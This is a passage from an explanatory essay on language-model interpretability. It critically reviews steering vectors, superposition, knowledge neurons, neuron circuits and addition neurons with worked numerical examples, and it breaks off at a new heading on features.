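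Two steering vectors can have equal effects because both work or because neither does, and telling these cases apart requires a no-steering baseline. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifts the traits, and they plot trait scores from zero strength upwards, but they don't report an effect size relative to that baseline.

This omission matters for the sentiment result in Llama. The contrastive vector and the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, had a cosine of −0.54, but the texts produced with them differed by a d of only 0.19. The theory allows this, as the toy vectors show. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the opposite direction describes the variation equally well. If the component had a strong effect on sentiment, reversing its sign would reverse the effect, so the two vectors would produce similar texts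 only if the sign happened to be right. If neither vector had much effect, the texts would be similar whichever sign was used.

Another result is evidence against equivalence. In a test with several kinds of prompt, adding the perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness by a d of about 0.7, even on prompts like those used to build v. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise normally lowers d by increasing the spread.

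So the experiments add little to the algebra. Researchers cannot use behaviour alone to determine the part of a steering vector that doesn't affect the output. If they know J, they can remove that part and keep the shortest vector with the same effect. In the toy network, that vector is (0, 1).

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that perpendicular components also matter a great deal. They assume that the change needed to express a concept is a sum of overlapping contributions from several concepts. Suppose the target concept contributes (2, 1) and another contributes (2, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The steering vectors (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) are equally close to this total. On their account, the first promotes the target more because it leans towards the target's contribution, while the second leans towards the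 other concept's. Someone who knows only the total cannot tell which side favours the target, and that side can change from one prompt to the next. This would help explain why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others.

### When the map can be anything

DAS looks for a variable along linear directions, so it may miss one that the model encodes in some other way, for example on a curve. More flexible maps between activations and variables could find such encodings, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that they can make the test meaningless. Under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm for the task.

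Suppose a researcher claims that a model first computes a variable Z and then combines it with the rest of the input, R. The researcher can build a lookup table with one row for every combination of Z and R, each listing an activation that makes the model give the answer the claimed algorithm requires. To patch Z, the researcher finds the row for the current activation, then inserts the activation from the row with the new Z and the same R. The model always gives the predicted answer because the researcher chose the activations to produce it. This requires only that different inputs have different activations and that the later layers can produce every answer from enough different activations to fill the table.

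The table carries out the entire algorithm. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this by training non-linear maps on language models with random weights. These models cannot complete names, but the maps still reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the name-completion task.

This is the same problem that control tasks revealed in probing, since a powerful enough map can learn the task itself. As with probing, it helps to limit the map to a rotation and a few dimensions, test it on new inputs, and check how well the same procedure does on a network with random weights. Each restriction needs a reason, however. Requiring straight directions is sensible if models mostly encode variables that way, but a patching test alone cannot establish that they do. Linearity is also not enough, since the illusory MLP directions were linear and persisted when the block's weights were replaced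 with random ones.

### Activations the model never has

In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation was (0, 1), although the second coordinate is 0 on every real prompt. The patch combined the projection from one real run with the rest of the activation from another, and no real prompt gives that combination. Patching along a direction can therefore create an unnatural activation, and steering with a large value of a is even more likely to do so.

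Grant and colleagues argued in 2025 that common interventions often produce unusual activations. They distinguished harmless ones, which don't affect later layers, from harmful ones, which activate dormant pathways. An unusual activation therefore suggests that an experiment may have failed, but doesn't prove it.

The 2026 experiments show why the choice of measurement matters. Random vectors moved the logits of Llama and Qwen about as far as some trait vectors did, while the random directions in Cho and colleagues' experiment hardly changed how often Qwen2-7B answered falsely. The models, steering strengths and layers differ, but adding a vector could plausibly change logits across the whole vocabulary without favouring true or false answers. A large change in the logits is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents a particular concept.

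Billa measured sensitivity more directly, by adding random vectors 1 per cent as long as the activation and recording how much later layers amplified them. In Gemma-2-2B, steering tended to work less well at layers with more amplification, with correlations from −0.73 to −0.99 across five kinds of task. Both measures change with depth, so this doesn't establish that amplification causes steering to fail, but it is a reason to expect unpredictable effects from adding an arbitrary vector at an early layer.

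Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping the projection within its ordinary range and checking whether the altered activation resembles any real one. They can also measure side effects. Billa divides the intended change in a word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, so a vector that works only through broad disruption gets a lower score.

### From control to use

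Successful steering shows that adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour. This may be enough for someone who wants a more polite chatbot, but it doesn't show that the activations move in the same direction when the model becomes more polite without steering.

Billa's experiments suggest one way that steering can succeed without the vector capturing how the model represents a concept. Steering with a contrastive vector made Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" to prompts about London, but only at a late layer. In other tests, a good predictor of success was how much the vector raised the target word's logit when passed directly to the output layer. A vector like this can work by adding "Paris" to the output, regardless of what the model computed about cities earlier. Similarly, a vector that makes a model sound more utilitarian could work by adding utilitarian wording to the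 output.

Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In the earlier days-of-the-week example, steering failed in the middle layers even though a trained network could already read the answer from the activations. Billa thinks the concept is present there in a form that later layers still have to transform. The model may well use that information, even though adding a mean difference doesn't reproduce it.

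The residual-stream direction for name order in GPT-2 small is a good example of the further evidence needed. Its projection clearly separates the two orders on ordinary prompts. Patching the whole residual stream has a similar effect to patching this direction alone, so the result doesn't depend on separating one direction from the rest of the activation. Makelov and colleagues also found that the heads that detect the repeated name write to this direction, and that it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for random vectors). Earlier layers can pass information on at the last token only through the residual stream, so no earlier component could set this direction by a route that avoids the patch.

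## Distributed representations and the single neuron

The location of the name-order signal in GPT-2 small is a layer, a token position and a direction, not a set of neurons. Whether a concept can also be located in specific neurons depends on how the network encodes it.

In a 1986 chapter, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart distinguished local codes, in which each concept has its own unit, from distributed codes, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Four units can represent four concepts with a local code, but six if each concept activates a different pair of units. Suppose theft activates units 1 and 2, and lying activates units 1 and 3. An observer who sees only that unit 1 is active can't tell which of the two is present. Different combinations of concepts can also produce the same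 activity, which can't happen with the local code. Theft together with the concept for units 3 and 4 activates all four units, and so does lying together with the concept for units 2 and 4.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Spread | One concept involves many neurons |
| Polysemanticity | One neuron responds to several concepts, usually unrelated ones |
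| Superposition | The network stores more concept directions than it has dimensions |
| Redundancy | The behaviour would survive with fewer neurons than normally contribute to it |

Spreading a concept across many neurons is enough to make each one look unimportant. Suppose a concept's direction has an entry of 0.1 for each of 100 neurons, so its length is 1. If an activation has length 1 along this direction, each neuron has a value of 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the projection. Zeroing one neuron lowers the projection only from 1 to 0.99, although zeroing all 100 lowers it to 0 and removes the concept.

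These 100 neurons could all respond only to this concept, so none of them has to be polysemantic. Whether they are redundant depends on how large a projection the later layers require. If it must be above 0.5, any 51 of the neurons are enough, but if it must be above 0.995, losing a single neuron breaks the behaviour. The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are a real example of redundancy, since Shilov and colleagues could remove any one of them with almost no effect on the prediction.

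Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe, where a single neuron responds to several concepts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. The simplest is a rotation. For example, a network with two neurons could store its only two concepts along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The network has enough dimensions to keep these directions at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other, but both neurons still respond to both concepts. The other two explanations are that the network represents concepts non-linearly, or that it builds its representations by composition without having separate features.

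### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition is easiest to see when three concepts, A, B and C, share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

If neuron 1 has a value of −0.5, either B or C could be present. A value of 0.5 could mean A at half strength, A with B, or A with C. The two neurons together are more informative. With only A present, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that replaces negative numbers with 0 outputs 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. With A and B present, the output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right concepts but halves their strength. With all three present, the output is 0 for every concept.

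Suppose a researcher zeroes neuron 1. If A was present, its projection falls from 1 to 0. If B was present, the activation becomes (0, 0.87), and its projection onto B falls from 1 to 0.75. The projection onto C falls by the same amount if C was present. The ablation therefore removes all of A and a quarter of each of the others. If the study's prompts involved only A, neuron 1 would look like a perfect "A neuron". The researcher would find the effect on B and C only by testing specificity, which means checking whether the neuron affects A more than other concepts.

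### The argument against crediting a single neuron

These examples suggest a general argument with three premises:

1. Each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.
2. There are more concepts than neurons.
3. Training doesn't line up the directions with individual neurons.

If all three hold, changing one neuron produces a mixture of several concepts' effects, with only part of each concept's effect included.

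The conclusion depends mainly on the premise about alignment. The rotated pair of concepts above is enough to support it, even though that example has enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Having more concepts than neurons guarantees only that some concepts lack a neuron of their own. Alignment is also a matter of degree. If a concept's direction has an entry of 0.95 for one neuron, that neuron supplies 0.95², or about 90 per cent, of the projection when the activation lies along the direction. Calling it the concept's main neuron would then be a reasonable approximation.

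### Are there more concepts than neurons?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can learn to store more concepts than it has dimensions. They invented the concepts, which they call features, so they knew exactly how many there were. Each input x was a list of features. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a shorter list of hidden numbers, h, and then reconstruct it:

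h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimised the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on errors in more important features. With b at 0, the reconstruction uses the same procedure that recovered A from the two neurons above.

In one experiment, the network had to compress 20 features into five hidden numbers. When every feature was always present, it stored the five most important in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were. The results were similar with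 80 features and 20 hidden numbers.

Rarity matters because concepts interfere only when they are present together. In the three-concept code, suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. When A is present, at least one of the other two is also present 75 per cent of the time. If each concept is present only 1 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 2 per cent, so the errors have little effect overall.

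In a space with many dimensions, the overlaps can also be much smaller. Two random directions in a stream of 2,048 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. If 20 other concepts were active at full strength along random directions, their combined interference with A would typically be about 0.1, which a later layer could often filter out.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy-model results apply to real networks. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so they can't be counted directly. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, far fewer than the number of subjects with an English Wikipedia article. It is therefore plausible that the model has more concepts than neurons, but this depends on what counts as a concept. The toy-model work roughly defines a concept as a property that a large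 enough network would devote a neuron to. Under that definition, the shortage of neurons depends on the network's size, and a bigger network might have a smaller shortage.

Even if many concepts share neurons in a model, a particular task may involve only a few of those concepts. Suppose a set of prompts varies A and never includes B or C. Neuron 1 then carries all the information about A, and it is correct to attribute A's effect on those prompts to neuron 1. This supports a claim about that task, but it doesn't justify calling neuron 1 the A neuron in general.

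Common concepts may also have directions of their own, as features that were always present did in the toy models. Shilov and colleagues speculate that language models devote small groups of neurons to frequent computations that need precise answers, such as grammatical agreement, because this reduces interference. They haven't tested this explanation, and they note that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

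### Concepts that need a plane

Some concepts can't be represented along a single direction. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Moving forward one day is then a rotation of about 51 degrees, and the same rotation takes Sunday back to Monday. A single direction couldn't represent the days this way, because equal steps along a line never lead back to the starting point.

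*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) cites studies by Engels and colleagues and by Csordás and colleagues as part of the growing evidence that networks don't always represent concepts along one dimension. This is a good objection to the premise that each concept is a direction, but it doesn't support attributing a concept to a single neuron. If one neuron records the first coordinate of the circle representing the days of the week, its value is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so that value doesn't distinguish them. The premise needs to say "direction or subspace", but the rest of the argument is unchanged.

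A subspace can still involve fairly few neurons. Shilov and colleagues describe work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. The model uses neurons from this set for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that respond to numbers with different periods, and no single neuron represents the answer. A response with a period of 10, for example, is the same for 3, 13 and 23, so it gives only the last digit.

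### Why neurons might line up with concepts

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no activation function, so rotating all the stored directions together leaves the output unchanged. The experiment can therefore show that the layer stores more directions than it has dimensions, but not whether concepts in a real network line up with neurons.

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference with word embeddings (token vectors). If a researcher applies an invertible linear transformation to every embedding, and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before. The first entry of each vector now means something else, so it can't have been special. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis. The residual stream's basis is also nearly non-privileged, since layers read from it and write to it through matrices. This is a reason to be careful with studies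 that treat its individual entries as units, as the "language network" experiments did. The outlier entries in those experiments suggest that the basis is somewhat privileged in practice.

MLP neurons are different because the network applies an activation function to each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation changes what the network computes, so the neuron axes are special. Training may therefore favor aligning concepts with neurons. For example, a neuron that stays at 0 unless one concept is present can filter out interference from others.

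This allows features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models seldom seemed to correspond to clean features. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to neurons, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. But a sparse basis only means that few neurons matter at a time, and each could still matter for different reasons on different prompts.

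### Unrelated concepts or one broad pattern?

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most polysemantic neurons, which seem to mix unrelated concepts, actually respond to one central pattern and its offshoots.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote treated it as a textbook case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, which would also explain why it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and why round shapes inhibit it. According to a later revision of the essay, the neuron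 still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalisation. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron first detects the letters "iy", then grows to detect "diy", and finally responds to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

Under superposition, concepts that share a neuron should rarely occur together, whatever their meaning, while under recursive generalisation they should be similar or linked by a chain of similar patterns. But people can often find a theme in an arbitrary list after the fact, so a fair test would use the proposed theme to predict the neuron's response to new inputs. It would also check how often people find convincing themes in random mixtures of inputs. The reported responses to pool tables and bullet trains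 are the right kind of evidence, provided Cammarata didn't use them to arrive at the theme.

*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. This seems to be the main disagreement. The essay estimates from a preliminary audit that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. If the poles are a neuron's positive and negative activations, as the word suggests, a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative could count as two clean poles. The toy models produced this arrangement when they stored features in opposite pairs.

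Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but could serve a quite different purpose in combination with another neuron.

If Cammarata is right, the effect of a neuron is much easier to describe, and the claim that it mixes unrelated concepts is often false. But a V-shape neuron is still a poor guide to whether a picture contains a cat, and the network presumably uses many other neurons to recognise one. The language neurons in the essay can also be very narrow. One tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. If neurons are usually that specific, a broad concept such as honesty would involve many of them, and Cammarata expects "deception" to break down into finer building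 blocks. On his view, individual neurons are more meaningful, but we are still unlikely to find a single neuron for honesty.

### Tensor product representations

A list of active concepts also leaves out how they fit together. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" involve the same concepts, so a model that only added their vectors would represent both sentences identically. A tensor product representation avoids this by giving each word a vector (the filler) and each position in the structure another vector (the role). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. The representation of the sentence is the sum of these grids.

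For example, let the fillers be (2, 1) for "actor" and (1, 3) for "chef", and the roles (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object. We can ignore the verb. With the actor as subject, the calculation is as follows, with each grid written row by row:

| Binding | Grid |
|---|---|
| Actor as subject | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| Chef as object | (1, −1, 3, −3) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) |

If we swap the two words, the sum is (3, −1, 4, 2), so the representation now records who sees whom. The first and third numbers are the same in both sentences, and every number depends on both words.

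We recover the subject by averaging the two numbers in each row of the grid. The rows (3, 1) and (4, −2) average to 2 and 1, which is the vector for "actor". Halving the difference within each row gives 1 and 3, which is the vector for "chef". A linear probe could do either calculation.

Zhang and McCoy propose that neural networks use representations of this kind. They tested this by fitting a tensor product, followed by a learned linear map, to the activations of several networks, including small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the real activation with one rebuilt entirely from the fillers and roles, these recurrent networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time.

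For language models, they used activation patching on pairs of prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right answer is "linguist", and the same prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist". They first patched in activations from a second run, as usual. They then repeated the experiment without the second run, making each replacement by adjusting a real activation by the difference that the tensor product predicted between "linguist" and "actor" as subject. Across all layers and positions, the two sets of patching scores correlated at 0.9998 or higher in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and differed by less than 0.002 on average.

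This striking match is weaker evidence for tensor products than it first appears. Only the subject changed, so a separate vector for each occupation in the subject position, with no roles, could in principle have reproduced the scores just as well. The adjusted activation also kept most of the original activation, so anything the tensor product failed to capture stayed in place. In a related test, the fitted representations explained over 60 per cent of the variance in language-model activations at the full stop, which could leave almost 40 per cent unexplained.

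The distinctive claim is that a word has the same filler vector in every role, and two other results address this more directly. Zhang and McCoy built probes for subjects and objects from one shared set of fillers, and these largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately for each role. In an exploratory experiment, the fitted representation also generalised to combinations of word and role that were absent from the training data. Both results are encouraging, although all the sentences followed one template and the researchers chose the roles themselves.

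Patching did locate the information by layer and token position. It was effective at the subject's own token in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. A distributed code can therefore have a clear layer and token position without being confined to individual numbers there. In the actor and chef example, zeroing the second number changes the recovered subject from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1) and the recovered object from (1, 3) to (1.5, 3), so it slightly damages both words without removing either.

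## Experiments on neurons, groups of neurons and learned features

The theoretical argument against attributing a concept to one neuron depends on how training arranged a network's directions, so only experiments can show how far the argument applies to a given model. Researchers have tested single neurons, small groups of neurons, and features that a second network learns from the activations.

### Knowledge neurons

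Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that BERT uses to complete facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used 27,738 facts about 34 relations, each in several wordings. To score a neuron, they raised its activation w from 0 to its normal value in 20 steps and measured the gradient of the right answer's probability at each step:

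score = w × average gradient along the way

This method applies integrated gradients to one neuron at a time. Apart from approximation error, the score is how much the answer's probability falls when that neuron alone is zeroed, so it has the usual weaknesses of zero ablation.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons shared by at least 70 per cent of a fact's wordings, which should filter out neurons that respond to a particular phrasing. They then adjusted the 70 per cent threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The overall average was 4.13, but this is little evidence of how many neurons a fact involves, because they had fixed the range in advance.

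Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. For neurons chosen only by their activation, both changes were below 2 per cent. The first result is partly to be expected, because the score used to select the neurons already measures the effect of zeroing them. Better evidence comes from web pages that played no part in the selection. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both halves of a fact (with the answer hidden), 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first half, and −0.018 on random texts. Facts about different relations also had almost no neurons in common.

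These neurons clearly contribute to the answers. But a fall of 29 per cent would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which often leaves the right answer the most probable. Much of the support for it must therefore come from elsewhere. Dai and colleagues also edited the weights attached to the neurons to update facts and erase relations, and they present these edits as preliminary.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, such as the agreement of "those" with "horses" in "Carl cures those horses". The method found one BERT neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of such words. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", which link contexts to likely words, and that these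 patterns aren't knowledge.

The grammar result doesn't establish this by itself, because a network could have some neurons for facts and others for grammar. It does show that the method picks out neurons that promote a particular word, whatever the reason. The tests of edited facts are more damaging. A model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If it gives "dentist" as the person who treats toothache, it should give the same answer for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts failed on both kinds of test. Editing the activations of knowledge neurons shifted BERT's probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer was most probable.

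The reversal test may be too strict, since a model could store the two directions of a fact separately and an edit could change only one. But the edited weights would then hold a way of completing one kind of sentence, which is close to what Niu and colleagues claim.

### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues read activations instead of changing them. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k neurons. If the best single neuron predicts a concept about as well as the whole layer does, the concept has something like a dedicated neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as k goes from 1 to 50, the information is spread over many neurons. They found dedicated neurons for some concepts and combinations of neurons for others.

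A probe that accurately predicts a concept from one neuron doesn't show that the neuron is unique, because a hundred others might predict the concept nearly as well. Like any probe, it also doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether small sets of neurons can also control behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing between "are" and "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoder features, because circuits needed far more neurons than features. Arora and colleagues traced most of this difference to the earlier studies' use of the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the computation. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

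Relevance patching (RelP), a relative of attribution patching, closed the remaining gap. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for the current input, so it can score every neuron in one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 of the 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model still preferred the right verb when all the other neurons were set to their average activations, and it lost that preference when these neurons were averaged instead.

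However, the task is narrow, because every sentence followed one of four templates. Average activations preserve whatever those sentences have in common, and the attention heads kept working, so the result supports the claim that about 200 neurons carry the *difference* between singular and plural in such sentences.

A second experiment used questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 such questions they tested, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model answer with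 the state instead of its capital.

These effects match the labels well, except that steering the group for "state" didn't change the top answer. But the six labels cover fewer than a tenth of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons partly because they were easy to describe.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit could pass tests like these and still differ from one example to the next, or matter equally for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how consistent circuits were across examples and how specific they were to each task. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's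 circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of its examples.

Consistency is the share of each example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, the study zeroed a task's own circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from zeroing the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Attribution method | Consistency (median, %) | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit (points) |
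|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

The circuits made of whole components are consistent largely because they share the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about any task. Zeroing such components damages addition along with everything else.

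The consistency of neurons was low but above chance. In a model with 300,000 MLP neurons, the top 10 per cent is 30,000 neurons per example, and 4 per cent of those is 1,200. If neurons were chosen at random, almost none would recur in half of the examples. Many of the 30,000 probably have scores close to zero, so their order may be mostly noise. But the generous cut-off can't fully explain the low consistency, because reuse was also much lower for neurons than for components with smaller circuits.

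This is compatible with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, because a small fixed set can carry one grammatical contrast across four templates even if most of the neurons that matter on any one example lie outside it. The neuron circuits in the larger study were also specific to their tasks and usually necessary for them. The exception was name completion, where zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That would make sense if these models do the task mainly with attention heads, as GPT-2 small does.

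For the same task and model, the circuits found by the two attribution methods shared only 23 per cent of their combined components and 16 per cent of their combined neurons. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent of their combined components. A list of the components responsible for a task can therefore depend more on the method than on the task, and researchers who publish such a list should at least check it with a second method.

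### Neuron communities

All these studies began with a task that people had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons first and then asked what they do:

1. Run Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. At the last token, score each MLP neuron by its activation times the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability, and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Connect two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
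3. Divide the resulting graph into densely connected groups, or communities, at six levels of fineness, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on millions of new prompts by zeroing neurons, with the tests of necessity and sufficiency described earlier.

The search produced thousands of candidates. One is the community of six neurons, mentioned earlier, that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". The whole community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". The method had no information about articles or vowels, so this is a convincing discovery.

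The community also shows that a group can be necessary when none of its members is. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six neurons, with the other MLP neurons in those layers zeroed except for the always-on ones. The average KL divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with all six removed. A neuron in layer 14 was by far the strongest alone, giving 0.68 when it was the only one of the six kept. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including that one, hardly changed the divergence. Removing the layer 14 neuron together with one in layer 5 gave 0.65, and removing a third raised this to 2.20.

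The intact model has more neurons that could compensate, so removing one there would probably have even less effect. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

"Sufficient" has a limited meaning here, because the tests leave the earlier token positions, the attention heads, the other layers and the always-on neurons intact. When the model predicts "essential" after "Diagnostic services play an", the rest of the network could have supplied almost all the information about that word's meaning. The six neurons account for what the MLP blocks in six layers add to the prediction.

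By this definition of "sufficient", communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7 per cent, and at least twelve of the model's 32 layers on 3.3 per cent. Some of this success is due to chance, because the researchers tested many communities and, for each one, every consecutive stretch of its list of layers. When they shuffled neurons between communities, about 3 per cent of prompts still passed for at least one layer. The real communities did much better, but most predictions remain unexplained. Some of these may involve small groups that the search missed, since it depends on the prompts, the attribution score and a method that puts each neuron in only one group at each level of fineness.

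### Addition neurons

The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are the best-understood group so far. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, began with directions. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer to a sum at the last token, just after that layer. They then measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the subspace:

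overlap = length of the vector's projection onto the subspace / length of the vector

They kept neurons with an overlap above 0.4. The best subspace for addition had 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would typically have an overlap of about 0.06.

Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Zeroing the other 14,300 or so neurons in that layer's MLP block lowered it only to 86 per cent. Most of this smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded a few neurons that matter for those sums.

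Separate searches for questions about months, weekdays and hours found sets almost entirely contained in the 28. To find the month six months after August, the model seems to add 6 and 8 and then convert 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the answer subspace from "6+8=" into questions about months, which made the model answer "February". Patching in the other direction made it complete sums with 14, the total before conversion to a month. When the model had answered a question about months wrongly, patching still produced the right total 63 per cent of the time.

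Neurons within the group also have different roles. One responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd total, and another when two even numbers add up to an even total. Zeroing only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 or 15. They therefore help to represent whether the total is odd or even, but calling either of them the addition neuron would be misleading.

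The study covers one model and only forward addition. It also didn't examine how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Do these results reach abstract concepts?

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify the communities found at one level of granularity. The labels are approximate, but the pattern is clear.

| Behaviour | Share of communities (%) | Share of explained prompts (%) |
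|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Formatting | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Grammar | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Completing a split word | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Recalling facts, copying from the text and calculating | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Mixed or unclear | 5.3 | 2.5 |

The communities that come closest to representing an abstract concept correspond to topics, such as football or abstract algebra, but even these promote the topic's *vocabulary*. The Texas neurons represent something less tied to one word, since suppressing them changes which state's capital the model names. But Texas is still a particular place, and the evidence comes from a single hand-picked circuit.

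This pattern partly reflects what the experiments can detect. They measure next-token predictions, so they work best for behaviours that show up in a single word. A researcher can test subject-verb agreement by comparing "is" with "are", but no single word shows whether a model is being honest. The search for communities also considered only the last position and favoured frequent behaviours. Its failure to find a group for an abstract concept is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

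Successes in finding neurons for grammar and addition do not show that a small group of neurons represents fairness or loyalty. Grammar and addition have a limited number of right answers, which the model needs constantly. An abstract concept has unclear boundaries and affects whole replies, so there is little reason to assume that a network stores it in the same way. Claims to have found value neurons therefore need separate evidence.

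### Features as the unit

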